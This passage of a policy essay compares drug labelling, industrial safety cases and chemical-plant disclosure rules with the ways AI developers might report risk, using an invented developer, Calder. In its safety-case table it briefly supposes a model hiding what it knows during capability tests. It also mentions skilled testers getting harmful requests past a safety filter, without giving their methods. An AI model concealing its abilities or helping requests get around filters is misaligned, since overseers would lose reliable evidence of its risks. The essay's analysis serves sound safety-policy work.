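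The European Medicines Agency began publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions in 2016. It removes details that could identify patients, and companies can propose redacting commercial secrets, but the agency decides. It suspended most of this work in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it only in 2023, which suggests that an agency needs staff as well as a legal basis to keep publishing.

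The FDA long treated its rejection letters as confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on what drug companies chose to announce. In 2015, FDA staff compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with about 200 for drugs it later approved, and that September it promised to release new ones promptly.

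AI developers could register their tests in the same way. Before testing Calder-3, the company would record the tasks, the pass mark, the hours allowed and who would run the test. If it then left out the 57%, the omission would be visible. The rejection letters are also a reason to publish an outside evaluator's objections in the evaluator's own words, since companies are bad at summarising criticism of themselves.

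### The rule of three

Even complete trial data can miss a rare harm. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − *p*)^3000. The highest risk that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. For any large number of patients *n*, the same steps give an upper limit of 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. If two million people later take the drug, as many as 2,000 could suffer liver failure even though no one in the trial did.

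Drug regulators can accept a label that initially omits a rare harm because they can correct it later. Doctors report cases, the evidence builds up and a warning is added, as happened with Fosamax. Some of that evidence comes from patients who are hurt before the warning appears.

This approach doesn't work for a harm that must not happen even once. Calder puts its residual risk at 0.1 percentage points a year. It would need 3,000 years without an attack to support that figure from a clean record alone, or 300 years with ten equally dangerous models on the market. Even then, the calculation would assume that the risk is the same every year, but models change every few months, and attackers, unlike patients in a trial, search for weaknesses.

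Millions of harmless conversations don't rule out rare dangerous ones. Anthropic searched the 133 million exchanges that contractors had produced without its biological-weapons filters and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if the search missed nothing and the exchanges were independent, the rate of dangerous exchanges could be as high as one in 44 million by the rule of three. At that rate, a service that handled a billion exchanges a day could have about 23 dangerous ones a day. The general public may also include a larger share of dangerous people than the contractors did.

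Evidence about such harms must therefore come from sources other than a count of victims. The pregnancy subsection of a drug label already includes evidence of this kind. Companies rarely test new drugs on pregnant women, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires the label to present evidence from humans, animals and pharmacology, in that order, and to name the source. Companies must also explain the mechanism on the label if the way a drug works could harm a fetus, and state if there are no human data.

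Calder could describe its blackout scenario in the same way. It could state that no known attack has used the model, and that in simulations the model succeeded at 57% of the tasks that would otherwise need a specialist. It could then use its threat model to explain how that ability could lead to a blackout. Readers would see which parts of the case come from experience and which from tests or reasoning.

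### Can a warning do harm?

Since 2005, antidepressants in the United States have carried a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007. *Emulating a randomized clinical trial with real-world data* recounts that the FDA had pooled the companies' trials and found that the odds of such thoughts or behaviour were 1.78 times as high among children on the drugs as among those on a placebo (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). There were no suicides in the trials, which covered about 4,400 young people, but the trials were too small to settle whether the drugs caused suicides. Even if all 4,400 had taken the drug, the rule of three would allow a suicide rate of up to roughly 1 in 1,500.

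The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, reviewed what happened instead. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias. These studies looked for abrupt breaks in existing trends around the time of the warnings. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* gives the main figures:

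| Outcome | Studies | What followed the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of young patients | 1 | Under 5% monitored on the recommended schedule, the same as before |
| Doctor visits for depression, and diagnoses | 4 | Down 20% to 45% |
| Antidepressant treatment and use | 7 | Down 20% to 50% |
| Drug poisonings and suicide deaths | 3 | Abrupt increases after flat or falling trends |

Care also declined among adults, whom the warnings did not target. Soumerai and his co-authors concluded that the boxed warning may do more harm than good and suggested replacing it with a routine warning.

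Their critics mostly dispute the last row. Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, searched American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 for changes in trend and found none at the time of the warnings. Among adolescents, the long decline reversed only around 2007, when prescriptions were also rising again, which is evidence against the theory that a lack of antidepressants caused the deaths. Among young adults, the decline had reversed years before the warning for their age group. A critique on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, adds that one study in the review counted all drug poisonings, including accidents, and that counting only the intentional ones shows a decrease instead of an increase.

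The fall in treatment is fairly convincing, because the studies are large and broadly agree, although drug companies also cut their advertising at about that time. The evidence for extra suicides is much weaker. Plöderl and Hengartner can't rule them out, because they had only 39 yearly figures and could have missed a modest effect. The warning was meant to prompt closer monitoring, but only one study had measured monitoring, so the reviewers urged caution on this point, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

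There is still a case for the boxed warning. *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), in the magazine Regulation, opposes it but quotes the argument that a doctor who sees a patient get worse soon after starting treatment may assume the drug isn't working yet and raise the dose, when the drug is the cause. A prominent warning could prevent that mistake. The same critics point out in *Barriers to Care Remain* that European regulators judged a warning in the ordinary text to be enough, so regulators who agree about a danger can still disagree about how prominent the warning should be.

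In November 2025, the FDA decided that another warning was too prominent. Drugs for menopause symptoms had carried a boxed warning since the early 2000s, after two large trials linked hormones to breast cancer, stroke and other serious harms. The FDA (2025) explained that the average participant was 63, while most women start treatment at around 50. The box also covered vaginal products that deliver much lower doses. The FDA cited a 2021 survey by Nappi and colleagues, in which about 34% of women aged 45 to 65 had moderate to severe hot flashes or night sweats. At that rate, about 14 million of the 41 million American women of roughly that age would have them (0.34 × 41), yet only about 2 million received a prescription for hormones that act on the whole body. Some of the others would not want the drugs or could not take them safely.

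The FDA asked companies to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on hormone-based menopause drugs. The heart disease and breast cancer warnings remain further down the label, but the dementia warning is gone. In *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025), Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, says he could counsel a patient for half an hour and the old boxed warning would still frighten her when she picked up the prescription.

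Critics of the decision object largely to how the FDA made it. As Perrone reports, Commissioner Martin Makary invited a dozen experts, most of them already in favour of the drugs, instead of convening one of the agency's standing advisory committees. A Yale researcher has since warned that the change could make the risks harder to see for women with a history of hormone-sensitive cancer, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). By late October the FDA had approved new labels for nine products. Manufacturers were making twice as many patches as a year earlier, and some patients still couldn't get them. The publicity probably accounts for part of the demand, but a boxed warning influences people far more than the same words on a later page.

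A developer or regulator that put a boxed warning on every new AI model would run the same two risks. Readers might stop noticing the warning, or hospitals and power companies might avoid models that would have helped them defend themselves. Only models that stand out from the rest of the market should carry the warning. The regulator should also set a date to review it, so that it doesn't stay for two decades because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

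### A label for Calder-3

The fixed format would be the easiest part of drug labelling to adopt. Each developer arranges its system cards differently, so a grid operator who wants to compare Calder-3 with a rival has to search both cards. If all cards used the same headings in the same order, the operator could quickly find each company's probability estimate, or the words "no estimate".

Ranking findings by severity would also help. In a long report, the finding that a model can replace a specialist in an attack on a power grid may appear among results on politeness and arithmetic. A report modeled on a drug label would list that finding first, along with what the grid operator should do about it, such as bringing forward a security upgrade.

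Regulator-approved wording is harder to apply to frontier AI. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months, and frontier developers release models more often than that. In the United States, courts could also strike down a warning written by the state while experts still dispute the danger. The regulator could instead set the headings, the units and the meaning of words such as "low", and let developers write the text. It could require approval only for changes that weaken a warning. Access to the underlying data would then matter more, because the regulator would not have checked the wording in advance.

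Some parts of the drug system have no counterpart in AI. The antidepressant warning was based on a difference that researchers had measured in trials, and two decades later they still disagree about whether the warning prevented deaths or caused them. No trial could test the estimate behind a warning about an AI-assisted blackout.

Drug labels also rely on doctors, who are trained to read them and can refuse to prescribe the drug. Anyone can open an account with Calder, and the grid operator worries most about a customer who would see the harm described in the warning as a reason to use the model. Grid operators and hospitals could do part of the doctor's job by understanding a technical warning and acting on it, but they can't stop a stranger from using the model.

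Finally, a patient who takes a drug gets the benefit as well as the risk, and can decline both. The 400,000 households in Calder's scenario may never have used the model and can't opt out of the risk. A contraindication means that the risk outweighs the benefit for a particular patient, so the concept doesn't apply when one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk. Drug law also doesn't leave the decision entirely to the patient, because the FDA has to judge that a drug's benefits justify its risks before any patient reads the label. No American agency makes that judgement about Calder-3 before its release, so a label would tell the households about a risk that only Calder had accepted.

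## Should developers publish a case for safety or the evidence of risk?

An operator may not run an oil platform in British waters until a regulator has accepted its safety case, a written argument that the platform is safe enough. Some researchers want frontier AI developers to meet a similar requirement before releasing a model. Critics reply that a company asked to argue that its model is safe will do so whether or not it is. They would rather have the company publish the evidence on both sides.

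### From Piper Alpha to the safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and caught fire, and the explosions that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator, as Thompson and Taylor (2018) recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*

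Britain adopted the idea in regulations in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that a case must show that the operator has adequate systems for managing safety and has reduced, or will reduce, the risk to people on board from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Operating an installation without an accepted case has been illegal since the end of November 1995.

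The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Britain formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of AI safety cases by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York. A nuclear operator needs an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and it revises the case from the first design until it has dismantled the plant.

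"Reasonably practicable" means that the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This British standard counts harm to other people, which securities law leaves out. An operator would therefore have to buy the $20 billion safeguard that a developer's shareholders had financial reason to refuse, because it would save everyone else far more than it cost.

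The standard is harder to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and they think the test of reasonable practicability eases the problem. But the test helps only once someone has put a finite value on the loss, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss.

The offshore regulator did challenge the safety cases that operators submitted. By March 1995 it had issued 13 notes on problems that operators had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded by installing or modifying equipment, looking for hazards more rigorously and protecting escape routes better against fire. The Health and Safety Executive suspected that the prospect of scrutiny had done at least as much good as the notes.

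It also looked at 13 installations whose cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned improvements. Total expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the fall. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figures came from the operators' own cases and assumed that they would finish the work. The regulator also warned that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Complying with the regulations had cost an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about the paperwork, though one said that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles".

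### How much does the public see?

Operators write safety cases mainly for the regulator and for the people who run the plant. Offshore operators' formal duties to share information are to the workforce's safety representatives, who receive a summary of the case, including any remedial work and its deadline. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, lists operators, engineers and senior managers among the users of a safety case. The public can see more of the case for a new type of reactor, because a company seeking the regulator's assessment of a design puts much of its safety documentation online and invites comments.

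Chemical sites in the European Union have the clearest duties to the public. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. For sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, it requires that the public always have access to general information about the hazards and their possible effects. This information must summarize the main types of accident scenario and the measures to control them.

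The directive's article on *Information to the public* also gives anyone the right to request the site's full safety report. If part of the report is confidential, the public gets an amended version, such as a non-technical summary, that still covers the hazards and their potential effects on health and the environment. People whom an accident could affect, as well as schools and hospitals, receive clear information on safety measures and what to do in an emergency at least every five years, without having to ask for it.

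Under a rule like this, the 400,000 households in Calder's scenario would get the outline scenario (level 2 of Calder's table) and a short account of the safeguards from level 7. None of the three state AI laws guarantees them an outline scenario. The rule would be harder to apply to Calder than to a chemical plant with neighbours to inform, because an attacker could use Calder-3 against any region. Calder could publish the outline, but it would have to send the practical instructions to grid operators and emergency services, who could prepare for an attack anywhere.

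### Claim, argument and evidence

The nuclear regulator divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, much as UK AISI does, and expects any assumptions behind an argument to be clear.

Suppose Calder also has a smaller model, Calder Lite, and claims that this model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Calder defines "meaningful" as raising a novice's chance of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks by at least five percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, names three kinds of test that could support the claim. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. In a red-teaming exercise, testers try to draw harmful help out of the model. In a benchmark evaluation, the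 model answers a fixed set of questions. Calder uses all three, and its figures are again invented for this example.

| Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory work stops most novices, and the model barely helps with it | In an uplift study of 400 novices, 13% of those with the model completed the tasks, against 12% of those without | The tasks don't resemble the real work, or the study was too small to detect the help |
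| The model cannot diagnose a novice's mistakes | On a benchmark about failed experiments, it scores 30% and specialists score 65% | Better prompting or further training raises the score, or the model is hiding what it knows |
| A novice could not rely on the model's advice | In three weeks of red-teaming, specialists found serious errors in every plan it produced | The novice uses another tool that catches the errors |

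The argument matters because readers can't conclude anything about weapons from a difference between 13% and 12% on harmless tasks until somebody explains why the tasks are a fair substitute. Feakins and colleagues found this step missing in a published AI template, in which a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. The table has several rows because the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects an important claim to be supported by several independent kinds of evidence. It also expects the operator to identify potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary.

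Calder's first row has a weakness that it should state there. With 200 novices in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.13 × 0.87/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6.5 points (1.96 × 3.3) on either side of the measured difference of one point, so it runs from −5.5 to +7.5. The model might therefore help novices by more than the five points that Calder itself calls meaningful. If the measured difference stayed at one point, Calder would need more than 500 novices in each group to rule this out. A reader who saw only "13% against 12%" would probably think the claim was secure.

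A safety engineer would consider even a larger study only part of the case. Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on tests at the time of release. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Calder's case would be stronger if it also covered what the company did during training, such as removing the most dangerous biology from the data, and how it would watch for misuse after release. It should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

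### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod, finished only the year before, should have caught the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, among them the fire that later destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's own team then rated the fire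 hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed, since by the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire are compatible with a risk of up to about 10% a year. It was also a poor guide to the safety of an ageing aircraft to which engineers had added a new refuelling system during those years. But people already believed the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the safety case as a formality. A developer could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors had been on the market for years without a disaster.

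Few of the people who knew the Nimrod best could have corrected its safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that none of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. The full text was accessible from only one computer terminal, at one of BAE's sites. If it had been published, a mechanic who had repaired the leaks might have noticed the fire hazard.

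Haddon-Cave had seen the same faults in other military safety cases. These cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, auditors checked the process and ignored the substance, and authors set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. He recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate the equipment and called "Risk Cases". The ministry rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, and military aviation still uses safety cases. The MAA's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, warns authors about the mistakes in the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017 but said they could become a "comfort blanket".

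### The burden of proof

The AI version of the idea goes back largely to two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and one by Clymer and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues distinguished several ways to make the argument. A developer can show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, as Calder tries to do for Calder Lite. If the model could cause one, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to do so.

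Each route puts the burden of proof on the developer. If Calder can't make the case that its model is safe, it shouldn't release the model, even if nobody has shown that it's dangerous. The nuclear regulator likewise advises its inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". Safety cases spread quickly in AI. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks, and that researchers at UK AISI have since drafted templates for particular risks.

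Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases about the dangers that worry him most. He argues that a company that failed to make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway, and that its managers would press for a document that made the company look good. He adds that researchers who spend months arguing that a model is safe may become worse at noticing evidence of danger.

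Greenblatt wants companies to publish a risk report instead. It would contain all the significant evidence that a reader needs to estimate the current and near-future risk, including evidence that the company would otherwise keep to itself. It would cover incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with staff and dangers that the company has too little evidence to rule out. The report would have to set out the strongest arguments for and against the risk being serious, but it wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is. Since experts disagree so much about AI risk, he thinks shared evidence is more useful to them than one company's verdict.

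He then considers the strongest objection to his own proposal, which is that evidence about a new model is likely to be sparse, and the company can hide it or avoid looking for it. With so little evidence, a developer required to prove safety couldn't do so, which suggests it should pause. If it only had to report evidence of risk, it could say that it had found nothing alarming, which would seem to permit it to continue.

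Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he expects that emphasizing safety cases would in practice produce bad ones. He doubts that calling a safety case poor would ever persuade anyone to take strong action. He also thinks this emphasis would make employees less likely to look for signs of danger.

### Who can say no?

Experience with the Nimrod and in the nuclear industry supports Greenblatt's prediction about weak cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns inspectors about a "good news culture" in which authors underplay uncertainty. It has found that expert judgement in safety cases usually favours the claim, and that an unsupported assumption in an early chapter can reappear as fact in a later one. These problems persisted under a regulator that can withhold permission to operate. An American developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a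 model, so it has even less reason to examine its own case critically.

Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is criticising safety cases done badly. In a proper one, engineers collect evidence about risk throughout development and build the argument from it. They are right about the method, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that had the method, the standards and an independent adviser. AI companies are new to safety cases and seem unlikely to do better unless someone insists that they follow the method.

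Putting the burden of proof on developers has little effect unless they have to persuade someone who can refuse. Under the offshore regulations, operators dealt with hundreds of objections because they couldn't legally run their platforms until the regulator was satisfied. The people with the power to refuse the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft didn't read it.

The reply Greenblatt considers is strongest when a developer hasn't looked for evidence of risk. Suppose Calder had never run its study of 400 novices. In a careless risk report, the company would truthfully state that it had no evidence of Calder Lite helping anyone make a weapon. In a safety case, the first row of the table would be blank, and any reader could see that evidence was missing. Greenblatt's format is supposed to prevent such omissions by having the company list the dangers that its evidence can't rule out, but this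 works only if the company is candid.

The record of actual risk reports is mixed. In its February report, Anthropic assumed that its biological-weapons filters were working, much as the Nimrod's engineers had assumed that the aircraft was safe, but it corrected the mistake in its August report. If Anthropic had only had to write a safety case for one release, it might never have returned to the subject. Anthropic also went on releasing models after METR criticised its February rating for automated research. That fits Greenblatt's view that a poor argument doesn't stop a company, though a risk report wouldn't force it to stop either.

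### What each format reveals about a worst case

Calder-3 shows how the two documents could differ even if their authors were honest and had the same files.

| | Safety case | Risk report |
|---|---|---|
| The blackout | A hazard that Calder has to show it controls | A risk on which Calder gathers evidence for and against |
| The test scores of 46% and 57% | Evidence to reconcile with a claim, with a temptation to lead with 46% | Both scores, and the reasons for the difference |
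| The filter | The reasons for thinking it works well enough | How often it failed, including any period when it was off |
| The residual risk | A conclusion, with a person who accepts it | Enough evidence to estimate it, but not necessarily a conclusion |
| The head of security's objection | Something to answer or leave out | Part of the interviews with staff |

A safety case reveals more about level 8, because the company has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A good one also reveals what would change the company's mind. Risk reports are better at revealing awkward facts at levels 5 and 7. A grid operator deciding how much to spend on security may learn more from the objection by Calder's head of security than from a long argument by the people who overruled it. Neither format deals well with a danger that nobody at the company has thought of. Calder left the theft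 of its model out of its residual risk, and could leave the theft out of both documents.

### A safety case inside a risk report

Developers can publish both a safety case and a risk report. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could include a safety case in the risk report and have it criticised there. Anthropic's August report already does part of this by combining a numbered argument about misalignment with an account of incidents that weaken the argument. Readers can then compare the company's reasoning with evidence it might have preferred to leave out of a standalone safety case.

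Clymer and colleagues proposed another remedy for one-sidedness, in which reviewers would read each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the defence industry has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. These objections have little bearing on the AI proposal, because it uses the term for a different document. Haddon-Cave's risk case was an improved safety case under a new title, whereas the AI proposal has a second team attack the first team's argument. The ministry's decision about the title is therefore not evidence that such a team would fail.

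A combined document also fits US law better than a compulsory safety case, because a state can compel facts with less legal risk than opinions. Alongside the evidence, a statute could require the company to disclose whether it has a written safety case for the model and, if so, which executive approved it. A company could legally answer that it has none, but customers, insurers and journalists would want to know why.

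Greenblatt wants developers to do something similar voluntarily, by announcing when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. That would put the burden of proof on developers, as supporters of safety cases want. But companies have an incentive to delay the announcement, so a law should require them to state whether they can still make that argument at set times, such as every major release, and should attach the same penalties to a false answer as to a false test score.

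Publishing the case for safety gets harder as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check such a claim, and if it is true, the results shouldn't help an attacker much. Calder could therefore publish most of its case for Calder Lite. Calder-3 does have a dangerous ability, so its case depends on the filter, and the evidence includes the methods skilled testers used to get past it, which could help attackers.

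## Would publishing threat models help attackers?

Calder's skilled testers got about one harmful request in five past its filter. If the company published their methods, anyone could copy them immediately. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the sentence "A criminal group uses the model to cut the power to a region in winter." Most of a threat model is more useful to an attacker than that sentence and less useful than the testers' methods, and developers and their critics disagree about how much of it is safe to publish.

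### Methods, attention and weak safeguards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists more than thirty types but does not estimate how common or serious they are. A developer that publishes a threat model risks giving away a method, drawing attention to a possible attack, or revealing a weak safeguard.

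A method can be precise data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or a general idea, if the reader is capable enough to work out the rest. Calder's annex, which describes each stage of the attack on the grid, could reveal a method in either form.

Published threat models could also help attackers in a subtler way, by directing their attention. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for one that works. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at focusing on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy, even if every fact in them was already public. A ranking of scenarios by Calder's best experts would save an attacker much of the search.

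Knowing about a weak safeguard helps an attacker choose when to act. Unlike the danger from the other two kinds of information, this danger can end, because Calder can repair its filter. It can't take back a method that people have already read.

Secrecy can also backfire, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

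### What the industry would publish

Frontier developers set out their position in a March 2025 Frontier Model Forum brief on biological safety tests, which sorts information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers drew out the model's abilities |
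| Private | The developer and, where they need it, the evaluator or national security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

The Forum would share threat models more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. For the most severe threats, it would keep the full threat model mostly private even within trusted networks. The public would still get the level of risk before and after safeguards, and an example question with anything dangerous removed.

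Many of the experts behind the brief wanted developers to publish how they had drawn out a model's abilities, but the experts did not reach a consensus. The brief therefore recommends sharing the details only within trusted networks, but suggests that developers could tell the public, for example, how many hours the testers spent.

The brief mixes commercial reasons for secrecy with safety ones, as Anthropic's redactions do. It would keep training data private partly because the data are proprietary. This doesn't make the tiers wrong, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is withholding information for commercial or safety reasons.

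### When silence gives the answer away

Under the Forum's approach, the tier can depend on the result. Some experts want extra openness about a model that lacks a dangerous ability, but a developer whose model has crossed a threshold may publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

Each of these choices is sensible by itself, but together they let outsiders infer that a model is probably dangerous when its developer publishes no details. Suppose outsiders think that 20 of every 100 new models have crossed a threshold (the figures here are invented). A developer always withholds details for those 20, and also does so for 8 of the 80 harmless models for commercial reasons. If it publishes no details about a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 71% (20/28), which gives an attacker a reason to try that model.

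If the developer had withheld the details for 40 of the 80 harmless models, the figure would be only 33% (20/60). Withholding details is therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when the company is usually open than when it also withholds details about many harmless models.

Under the Forum's plan to publish the overall risk level, the public would at least learn that a model is dangerous. But readers would get the least evidence about the most dangerous models, and they couldn't tell whether "high" should have been "critical". Developers could avoid much of this problem by deciding before a test which items to publish, then publishing them whatever the result. A specific vulnerability would still need separate treatment, because publishing it on schedule could put people in danger.

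### The case for publishing more

Outsiders need the threat model to judge Calder's 40-hour threshold. The Forum would let trusted researchers see it, but whoever chooses them may leave out the person who would spot a mistake. For example, the mechanics who repaired fuel leaks on the Nimrod aircraft had never seen its safety case.

There are also too many defenders to keep a threat model secret. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and 6,000 hospitals. A document sent to all of them will leak, so a developer might as well write them a version that is safe to publish.

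Sixteen developers have already agreed to weigh these benefits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they promised public transparency about how they manage risk, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Belfield emphasises that this wording calls for proportionality. A company that withholds a threat model should therefore be able to name both the danger avoided and the benefit to society that is lost.

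Finally, much of the material is already public in outline. Meta publishes short scenarios for biological and cyber attacks, and novelists have described blackouts for decades. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that each citation of a public hazard, though it may seem nearly harmless, makes truly dangerous technical details a little easier for everyone to find. His argument is convincing for laboratory methods, but much less so for an outline that anyone could think of in a minute.

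Neither side can point to much evidence from AI itself, but other fields have had the same argument for decades.

### The worst cases of 15,000 chemical plants

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Six years later, the US Congress required plants that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to analyse a worst-case release. Each plant estimates how far the chemical would travel and how many people live within that distance. It includes the results in a risk management plan, which Congress wanted the public to see.

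More than 15,000 plants had to file a risk management plan. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) believed that regulation alone could not make the plants safe, and it counted on neighbours and local officials to demand improvements once they understood the danger. It designed an electronic form for the plans so that it could post them on the internet.

The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the scenarios for targets anonymously. The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) recounts that the EPA posted the plans without the worst-case sections, but people could still request electronic copies of those sections under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which suspended the right to request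 the scenarios for at least a year. In that time, the government had to assess both the added risk of terrorism and the pressure that publicity puts on plants to become safer, and then write a rule.

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) found that a terrorist would want to know how far a chemical would travel, the population within that distance and the buildings nearby. No one had carried out such an attack in the United States, but the police had recently stopped two plots.

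The scenarios had never been public, so the EPA assessed the benefits of publishing them by looking at a different programme, in which factories publish their routine emissions of toxic chemicals. Factories that the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than the others. This comparison probably overstates the effect of publicity, because a factory named after an unusually bad year will tend to improve anyway. However, factories with fairly low emissions also made larger cuts after bad press, which is harder to explain that way.

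The agencies admitted they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths each option would prevent or cause. They decided against full publication because an attack would probably do more damage than an accident, and because the danger would begin immediately while public pressure would take time to work.

The rule of August 2000 divided the information by how people could get it:

- Anyone can read the worst-case scenarios in a federal reading room. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* explains that visitors may take notes but not copies, and may see up to ten plants a month. The government set up 55 of these rooms, according to an EPA filing on omb.report.
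- Anyone can enter an address online and learn whether a release from at least one plant might reach it.
- The less sensitive details can go on the internet. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, includes the concentration of the chemical and whether it is a gas or a liquid.
- Local emergency planners may show residents the scenarios for plants that could affect their area.

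Critics of the rule argued that the information was already public, because anyone could calculate similar results from other sources. The Department of Justice and EPA replied that the calculations took effort and skill, and that no existing source let a user search and compare reliable figures for the whole country. Criminals also tend to avoid asking for information in person, so the agencies allowed handwritten notes. Copying thousands of plans by hand would take a long time, and readers would trust the notes less than a government document.

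### What happened to the chemical data afterwards

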